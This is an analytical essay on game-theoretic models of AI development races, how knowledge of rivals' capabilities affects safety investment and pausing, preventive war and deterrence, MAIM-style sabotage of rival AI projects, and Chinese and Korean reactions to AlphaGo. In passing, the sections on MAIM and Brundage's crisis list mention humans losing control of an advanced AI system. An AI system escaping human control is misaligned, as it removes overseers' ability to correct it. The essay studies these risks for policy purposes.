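Governments and companies that could see more of a rival's laboratories would have to guess less, but they would not necessarily be more careful. A developer that learns it is far ahead has time to work on safety, while one that learns its rival is close behind may neglect safety to stay in front. Researchers have built formal models to work out which effect is stronger. They specify what each competitor knows, wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own.

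### When safety costs speed

Several later models build on the one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
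4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets nothing.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, they all choose the same safety level. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams take more care, because they will probably win anyway, and weak teams take more risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's caution depends on how close the second team is.

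Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D. Letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s to it. It prefers to let the leader win only if s is at most D/e, so the leader cannot be safer than that without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If e is 0.5 instead, the chance falls to 40 percent.

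This formula includes both capability and intention. The lead reflects capability, while enmity largely reflects what the second team fears the leader would do after winning. Halving the lead is exactly as dangerous as doubling the enmity, so a leader that convinced its rival of its good intentions could be more careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster in a race between two teams, as an average over all the capabilities they might have.

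| Enmity and range of capabilities | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. If capabilities are private, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too. If capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the race is close, even if both teams are strong. As the range of capabilities widens, races between two weak teams become rare faster than close races do. In the last row, where enmity is lower and capability matters little, public knowledge is safer.

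Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that can compare each new model with the last now know more.

Knowing each other's capabilities can also help rivals reach a deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge makes winning matter less, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose enmity, e, is 0.8, firms pledge half their profits, and they value a donated dollar at 60 cents. Effective enmity falls to 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 can raise its safety from 0.375 to 0.6. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities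 often widens the range of pledges that firms would gain from joining. But the deal faces a commitment problem, because a winner with such powerful AI might be able to break its pledge with impunity.

### When the stronger side can lose

The most capable team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a model of two states racing for a dangerous military technology. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. Decisiveness here means how reliably the stronger side wins, whereas a decisive strategic advantage concerns how much the winner gains.

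Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness and hostility are both high. In their main example, public information becomes more dangerous when decisiveness reaches m = 6. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners on safety gains a state little, so even close rivals that can see each other's capabilities stay fairly safe. Secrecy is more dangerous in that case, because a state that believes it is weak may still gamble.

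The risk can be almost the same whether capabilities are private or public. With infinite decisiveness, the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5 percent in both cases for the hostility and range of capabilities in this example (e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44).

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
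|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match it | The United States wrongly believed it was far behind in missiles and built them quickly |
| **Capabilities public** | The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months | Most states without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and do not race |

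The missile case supports only part of the theory, since the United States kept building missiles after it learned how few Moscow had. The atomic bomb is a similar case. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Both programmes continued after the fear that had justified them had faded, which fits the view that domestic interests matter.

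The atomic bomb also shows that a race can become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it had begun to hide its research and was spending far more on the project. If AI follows the same course, publishing information about capabilities could become more dangerous as developers grow surer of how to build superintelligence. Nobody has a good way to measure decisiveness, though, so it is hard to say when this would happen.

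The analysis so far assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but an AI company that is losing the race can also release a dangerous model. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow either side to cause a disaster, the risk rises under all three information conditions. Each side's own precautions protect it less, so it invests less in them.

A wide gap does not always calm the weaker side, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford's work also implies that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries in return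 for the laggard giving up one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is medium-sized.

### Stopping when a rival can see it

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Further progress also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped.

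A firm deciding whether to continue compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the chance that this progress would cause a disaster. It stops when the chance of disaster reaches the percentage gain. A disaster would destroy all its future profits, so a 5 percent chance of disaster cancels out a 5 percent rise in those profits.

Suppose each month of progress raises a firm's profits by 5 percent, and the monthly chance of disaster starts at 1 percent and doubles every year. The firm will stop after about 28 months, when the chance of disaster reaches 5 percent. If each month of a rival's progress lowers the firm's profits by 2 percent, and the same is true for the rival, each gains only 3 percent a month when both continue. Both would be better off stopping after about 19 months, when the chance of disaster reaches 3 percent, but they continue to month 28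 because each ignores the harm it does to the other.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither continues past 28 months. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Visibility therefore prevents the worst outcome, though the firms still go further than they would if they acted together.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm notices its rival's stop only after a random delay. In the meantime, the firm that stopped loses customers and remains exposed to disaster. In one example the technology is so dangerous that both firms should stop immediately, but if the average delay is longer than 15 periods, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops. With shorter delays the race always ends, because even a small chance that the rival notices in time justifies stopping. If both firms stop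 now, each can expect future profits worth ten times what it currently earns in a period, compared with about 1.2 times if they race forever. Each firm would still rather be the second to stop, so they may go somewhat too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

### How faster detection can backfire

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it could equally be a firm that thinks the danger is exaggerated. They define trust as the belief that the rival is not this type. Because trust is about the rival's intentions, their model includes both intention and capability, and capability determines profits and danger.

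They find three zones of trust. The figures in the table are for the same example with an average detection delay of two periods.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Neither firm ever stops, and a disaster is certain |
| About 9–17% | Two equilibria exist: rational firms stop immediately, or they never stop |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may still stop immediately, and the chance that two of them race forever falls quickly as trust rises |

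If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. Firms need so little trust because racing is almost suicidal in this example. They would need more if the danger were smaller.

Faster detection can keep the firms from stopping together, but it helps if one stops first and hopes that the other follows. If both expect to stop on a certain date, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. When confirmation takes a long time, waiting for it is dangerous, so both keep to the date. Faster detection makes waiting less dangerous, and if both wait, neither stops. If one firm stops first, a rational rival that detects this sooner will respond sooner.

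Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 periods, the firms can still stop together. Between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, stopping together no longer works and stopping first is still too risky, so every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about 0.56 periods. Even with instant detection, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 30 percent.

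A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm between rivals that barely trust each other. In this example, the problem disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12 percent chance that the other is rational. Increasing trust before or while improving monitoring would avoid the dangerous middle range.

### The longest lag that allows pacing

Companies can slow down without stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. A firm that races develops at full speed, set at 1. The safe level of capability, which is the most that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises more slowly, at speed g, and a firm that paces develops at that speed. If either firm's capability rises above the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

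Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and h the rate of disaster while capability is above the safe level. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and g = 0.5, and h doesn't depend on how far above the safe level the firms go. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), or 0.25. When h is below 0.25, the extra growth outweighs the danger and they race.

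If its rival will race anyway, a firm that slows down gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a, or 0.5. When h is between 0.25 and 0.5, the firm will slow down if it expects its rival to slow down and race if it expects its rival to race. When h is above 0.5, the firm does better by slowing down even if its rival always races. Better safety research makes slowing down easier. If g rose to 0.9, the two limits on h would fall from 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.05 and 0.1.

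Fudenberg and Koh next add a deployment lag, L, during which a firm can hide its latest progress. In the middle range of h, the firms can deter each other from racing if each paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races from then on. The lag gives a firm that cheats a head start before its rival reacts. With a lag of 1.30 periods, the cheating firm's lead reaches 0.65, and its profits are 38 percent higher than if the rival had kept level.

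Whether cheating pays depends on how quickly the value of future profits shrinks. With a discount rate r, the rate is k1 = r − a + bg + h while the rival is still pacing, and k2 = r − a + b + h once the rival races too. In multiples of current profit, the two choices are worth:

- cheating: 1/k1 − exp(−k1L)(1/k1 − 1/k2);
- pacing: 1/(r − g(a − b)).

With r = 0.6, pacing is worth 2.86. If h is 0.35, then k1 is 0.20 and k2 is 0.45. Cheating is worth 2.22 if the rival notices immediately, but 3.48 if the rival takes three periods to notice. Pacing and cheating are worth the same at a lag of about 1.30 periods, so pacing can't last if the lag is longer than that.

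| Disaster rate, h | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None |
| 0.30 | About 0.60 |
| 0.35 | About 1.30 |
| 0.40 | About 2.24 |
| 0.45 | About 3.86 |
| 0.50 or more | Any |

If a period is a year, an h of 0.35 means a 30 percent chance of disaster during a year of racing, and the longest lag that allows pacing is about 16 months. A lag of 105 days, like the one between internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of a similar model, would rule out pacing only if h were between 0.25 and about 0.275. With these numbers, a few months of secrecy matter much less than how dangerous the firms believe racing is. Real lags can be longer because some models are never released, but outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten them.

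A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at any lag. In the model, a hidden system is assumed to earn nothing and endanger nobody until its release. But Anthropic's staff already use the unreleased Model 2 heavily for coding, so a hidden system can help its developer, and could do damage, before any rival learns of it.

### More rivals, disputed danger and unequal harm

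Most of these models have only two competitors, while the United States alone has three leading AI companies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, which allows any number, extra teams usually increase the danger. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent when capabilities are public, and from 0 to 60 percent when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely, because a larger field is then more likely to include a strong team that can win safely.

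Trust is also harder to sustain in a larger group. A company that is 80 percent sure that each of four rivals would stop can be only 41 percent sure that all four would, if their types are independent. Fudenberg and Koh show, however, that the limit on how far firms go also holds for more than two firms when everyone sees every stop immediately and knows that the others are rational. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran races between two to five AI agents and found no consistent effect of adding competitors. Some of the agents could recite the rules but could not keep track of the game, so their choices are weak evidence about how companies would behave.

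People may not calculate as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player could take a safe step or a longer, unsafe one that paid more immediately. Unsafe steps increased the chance that the player would lose everything after winning, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe step. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

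Both that finding and the effect of falling behind came from analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. The evidence for the effect of falling behind is weaker, since it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. If people do copy what they see, visibility would let rivals reward each other's restraint, but it would also spread recklessness.

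The models also assume that competitors agree on how likely a disaster is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. In the pacing example, a firm that estimates h at 0.2 would race no matter how much it could see of its rival, even if the rival estimated h at 0.45. The more worried firm would then face what Fudenberg and Koh call a crazy competitor, although the two firms might disagree only about the science.

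It also matters whether the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a technology remains dangerous after both firms stop developing it, a firm should stop when its percentage gain from continuing falls to the increase in risk divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current risk. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent, and another year of development would raise profits by 5 percent and add one percentage point to the annual risk. If the current risk is 5 percent, the threshold for the gain is 10 percent (1/10), so the firm stops. If the current risk is 25 percent, the threshold is 3.3 percent (1/30), so the firm continues. A firm that expects disaster has less future profit to lose, so convincing it that the danger is high could make it more reckless.

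All these models treat visibility as fixed, but competitors can change it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would lengthen the lags that make pacing difficult. Spying can reduce secrecy, but it can also speed up the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

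Hopes for mutual restraint depend on the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe can harm a state more than a safe victory would benefit it. If both states consider the harm great enough, they pause out of self-interest. If they consider it smaller, they race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, both sometimes prefer a joint pause but neither trusts the other to keep it. In other cases, a confident leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up.

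Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more inclined to race when they are more confident that superintelligence is possible. Seeing a rival's progress could make them more confident, even if they learned nothing about the rival's aims.

A government that fears conquest more than an accident has less reason to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this case by leaving out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Such a government might also attack its rival instead of trying to outpace it, but these race models omit that option, which models of preventive war include.

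## What rapid progress does to deterrence and the risk of attack

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes cannot. One reason is that each government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to misrepresent them. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because whichever side grows stronger may later break the deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is the greater danger.

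### How a fast shift in power can cause a war

Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 1 a year. Each values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10. A war lowers each country's payoff by 1, once, and the winner keeps the prize forever. One country is declining. It would win a war today with probability 0.6, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to it.

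Next year the declining country's rival will be stronger and will concede only what the declining country could then get by fighting. This year the rival can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. If the declining country's chance of winning falls to p by then, waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (10p − 1).

| Cost of war | Chance of winning next year | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting |
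|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 5 | 5.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5 | 4.60 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

When war costs 1, the declining country waits if its chance of winning falls from 0.60 to 0.58 but attacks if it falls to 0.50. When war costs 6, it waits even though it expects to get nothing after this year. The speed of the decline matters more than its size. If the chance fell from 0.60 to 0.50 in five yearly steps of 0.02, the country would do better to wait every year.

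Both countries would do better with a lasting deal than with a war now. If the rival gave up 0.55 a year forever, the declining country would get 5.5 instead of 5, and the rival would keep 4.5 instead of 3. But once the declining country's chance of winning had fallen to 0.50, it would accept 0.4 a year, and the rival would have no reason to give more. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes that after a large and rapid enough shift, the formerly weak side "is certain to want to renege".

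The declining country can have reason to attack even if its rival is not hostile today, as long as the rival would later bargain as hard as its new strength allows. Intentions still matter, because the declining country might believe that its rival would hold back. It would do better to wait if it saw more than about a 22 percent chance that the rival would voluntarily give it 0.6 a year after the shift. However, a promise to do so would face the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

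Powell finds the same mechanism in crises where striking first brings an advantage, and in bargaining over things that affect future power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advanced chips are similar, since a concession on them today would strengthen China in later negotiations. Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If deterring a rival is expensive enough year after year, a government may prefer to fight once and remove the threat.

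### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could lead to war in this way. They examined three scenarios in this working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusion.

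Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that RAND thinks matter most:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect;
- how well a preventive attack would work;
- what the attack would cost;
- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems.

In the example above, the shift takes one year, a war settles the dispute for good, and the rival is sure to use its advantage. With AI, none of these conditions is certain. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, countries that fall behind have time to catch up. If AI improves itself quickly, the shift could be far larger than a fall from 0.60 to 0.50. An attack might also fail to settle the dispute, because the country attacked can rebuild its data centres and its researchers will remember what they learned.

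RAND considers an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that much the same beliefs might persuade the United States to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and states put survival first, a race also raises the risk of a war between great powers, because American officials who want to race for this reason should expect Chinese leaders to reason the same way.

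RAND also finds an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. A country with a monopoly has a reason to attack while it is ahead, because its advantage will shrink as others catch up, and its AI might make an attack easier. The main precedent is reassuring, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949. But American intelligence had expected the monopoly to last some years longer, so leaders may have felt less pressure to act than they would in a fast AI race.

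### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

In the example, peace holds if war would be destructive enough, and a war between nuclear powers would be extremely destructive. AI would therefore be most dangerous if it let one country disarm another without suffering retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon considers this unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

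An attacker trying to destroy a rival's arsenal would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, and hit them all at the same moment. If the rival has 200 hidden launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying them all is only 13 percent. AI might raise the chance for each launcher to 99.99 percent, which would raise the chance of destroying them all to 98 percent. But no leader could be sure of such a figure, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal.

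A near-perfect missile defence would be at least as hard to build, and the enemy could get around it with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into the attacker's cities. Fearon notes that Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He also thinks some limits apply to any AI, however intelligent. For example, AI could not predict a general's route of attack if the general chose it by privately tossing a coin.

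Fearon therefore doubts that even enormous economic growth would let a country with AGI invade a nuclear power. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so a weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the stakes.

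This argument applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons and can keep them safe from attack. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, although he guesses that AI will generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. He also accepts that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate until that country took countermeasures, and that the resulting arms race could be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

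### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the possibility of escaping nuclear retaliation more seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They suggest that AI might expose nuclear submarines by making the ocean "transparent", or locate every mobile launcher. Fearon relays one possible response to a transparent ocean, keeping the submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

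Their proposal, MAIM, is meant to stop any state from getting that far. It works as follows:

1. A state tries to reach superintelligence alone and ahead of its rivals.
2. The rivals expect to be in danger whether the state controls its AI or loses control of it.
3. They threaten to sabotage the project. The mildest methods would covertly degrade the training of a model, and the most extreme would be strikes on data centres.
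4. Sabotage is relatively easy, so the threat is credible.
5. Each state therefore gives up trying to dominate the others, though it can still use AI to strengthen its economy and army.

In the example, successful sabotage would keep the declining country's chance of winning near 0.60 for less than the cost of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the AI superpowers are already in roughly this position.

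MAIM requires states to notice a dangerous project, tell it from ordinary commercial work, judge how close it is to success, and check afterwards that any sabotage worked. The target must also understand why it was attacked, or it may mistake the sabotage for the start of a war. To make this easier, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend transparency about data centres and clear warnings of how a dispute would escalate. They also recommend building AI facilities far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

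AI Frontiers doubts that states could see enough to avoid false alarms and missed advances. Delaney is more confident that China could follow American AI closely. But if Chinese leaders share some of their scientists' doubts about language models, they might see an American project clearly and still not consider it a threat.

The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither could trust its intelligence enough to start a war over it, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. The essay also argues that the threat probably wouldn't deter progress, especially if a state hopes to reach superintelligence before an attack comes.

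MAIM's supporters have an answer to the concern about the number of targets, since covert sabotage aims to spoil a training run without destroying a whole industry. But Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' volume, points out that attacks subtle enough to conceal may achieve less. A state might then have to choose between sabotage that does not stop its rival and a strike that could start a war.

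Agreed safety standards may make the missing threshold easier to supply. Brundage, writing in the same volume, distinguishes a preventive strike from a coalition's threat to act against anyone who breaks such standards. A state that knew the standards would know what to avoid. But no such standards exist yet, and a state that wanted dominance would have little reason to agree to them.

The two camps also give opposite advice about protecting data centres. According to Clark, RAND recommends dispersing and hardening them so that an attack would achieve less. MAIM depends on their staying vulnerable. Mueller doubts that the United States could stay vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because many private companies own its AI facilities and some of those facilities could replace others. If he is right, MAIM would restrain a country with one large project better than a country with many.

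### A quick advance or a long ambiguous one

Sarah Kreps thinks the long approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. In this "pre-AGI zone", as she calls it, governments know that something important is coming but not how advanced their rivals are, what they intend or what would provoke them. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could track it through published test results, computing power and other signs.

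Kreps also hopes that AGI itself would reduce misunderstandings. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and could agree on common methods so that their forecasts did not differ too much. She recognises that a country that shared information might be at a disadvantage if its rival hid its own, and that governments might trust faulty forecasts.

Her precedent is weaker than it looks, because most of those crises came after both countries had the bomb. The arrival of a technology evidently doesn't end uncertainty about how a rival will use it. More visibility can also cause a war as well as prevent one. Suppose the declining country in the example cannot tell whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.58 or to 0.50:

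- If it thinks the two are equally likely, waiting is worth 4.96 and it attacks. Better information would stop it from attacking when the fall was going to be small.
- If it sees only a 30 percent chance of the larger fall, waiting is worth about 5.10 and it does not attack. Better information would make it attack when the fall was going to be large.

Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger. Companies under pressure cut corners on safety, and governments have less time to understand what is happening. He expects four kinds of crisis to become more likely:

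- a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010;
- an attack to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous AI capability;
- a biological attack or cyberattack by a state or a small group using AI;
- humans losing control of an advanced AI system.

During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to build diplomatic channels. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, before governments have anything comparable in place.

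Brundage and Kreps also differ widely on timing. Writing in 2025, Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, while Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Models such as Mythos have since made her estimate look long. If the ambiguous period lasts only a few years anyway, there is less to gain from shortening it and more reason to worry about accidents along the way.

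Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about speed and partly about visibility. Kreps assumes that a fast advance can be visible, but racing competitors have more reason to keep secrets. Secrecy in a fast race would leave each side guessing, with less time to correct a mistake. Without secrecy, her argument is strongest against wars that start from misjudgement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes such a war, in which a secret cyberattack has already disabled one side's forces without its knowledge, so both sides start fighting expecting to win.

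Visibility does much less to solve the commitment problem. Both countries in the original example know exactly what will happen, and they still fight. They would avoid war only if the shift were slower, the war were more destructive, or a promise could survive the shift. RAND's low estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on speed, while the dispute over whether MAIM can work is mostly about visibility. Fearon disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly because he doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, even if it advanced quickly and in secret.

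### What leaders believe, and how to avert an attack

Even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a leader who disagrees with him might still start a war. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than how fast it is actually approaching. Someone who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain total dominance has the same motive to attack as someone who is right. Mueller still considers a major war relatively easy to deter, because leaders seldom knowingly take large risks and can see that such a war would be destructive. He worries more about limited attacks that seem to take little effort and be deniable but could escalate.

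He also warns against assuming that China wants to attack. Its leaders might let the United States reach AGI first, copy the technology through espionage and then put it to better use. Sabotage would destroy the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI that a private company had built.

Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack.

| Approach | What a government might do | Main difficulty |
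|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Harden, hide or duplicate AI facilities, or damage the enemy's means of attack first | Protection costs money in advance and the attacker can pick the weakest point, while striking first could start the war |
| Threaten and respond | Promise retaliation against anyone who attacks | The threat may not be credible, and the victim may not know who attacked |
| Reassure and reward | Share technology, be more open, or offer benefits that stop if the rival attacks | Reputations change slowly, and either side may break its promises |

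The threat of retaliation in kind might not deter a country that is losing the AI race, because it might be willing to lose some of its own data centres to destroy better ones in the leading country. Threats also do little to deter a country that expects to be ruined if it does nothing. Mueller cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same way, so he thinks threats should come with reassurance.

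The approaches can also conflict. A country cannot make its data centres as safe as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and technology it shares may help the rival attack. Mueller favours measures that avoid this problem, such as getting better at identifying who is behind a cyberattack and spreading out facilities so that no single loss is crippling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on this idea, proposing that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

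Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army, since an insecure rival may believe it. He acknowledges that the US government has little control over this, because AI companies shape people's expectations much more than it does and have strong reasons to raise them when looking for investors.

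## What the United States and China have responded to

In March 2016, nine years before Mueller gave this advice, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's best Go players. The program could only play Go, and its makers had no military purpose, but Chinese officers studied the match for what it meant for war, and it raised their army's expectations of AI. For this episode and the later ones, we can ask what changed, what the other side could see of the change, how the other side responded, and which of the three views would have predicted that response.

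### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) reports that Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo led the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to hold high-level seminars. PLA thinkers took the defeat as evidence that AI could do the kind of complex analysis that commanders do. Some expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up, making human approval of each decision a handicap. According to *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), the PLA also saw AlphaGo and successful poker programs as proof that AI would work in wargames. Another DeepMind program inspired a later Chinese wargame, AlphaWar.

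*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Interest was minimal until 2015 and then grew quickly. The most cited article explains how AlphaGo works and what an army might do with it. One of its authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University, argued elsewhere that a country could fall behind in tanks or communications and still recover, but that with AI, "war may not give you time to catch up".

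A count of articles cannot show whether this was a reaction to American capability or to American aims. It looks like a reaction to capability, because AlphaGo showed what an American-owned laboratory could do, not what the United States intended. But the Pentagon had announced new aims shortly before, when it launched the "Third Offset" in late 2014. Chinese writers understood this strategy as using AI to keep America's military advantage over China and Russia, and they were discussing it before AlphaGo won.

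South Korea's reaction helps a little in distinguishing responses to capabilities from responses to intentions. It is an American ally, yet within days of Lee Sedol's defeat by AlphaGo, its government promised about $860 million for AI research. Fear of American intentions cannot explain that promise, but commercial ambition or the shock of watching a national hero lose on television could. Publicity probably mattered as well as capability, since the response had been much quieter two months earlier, when DeepMind published its method and a win over the European champion.

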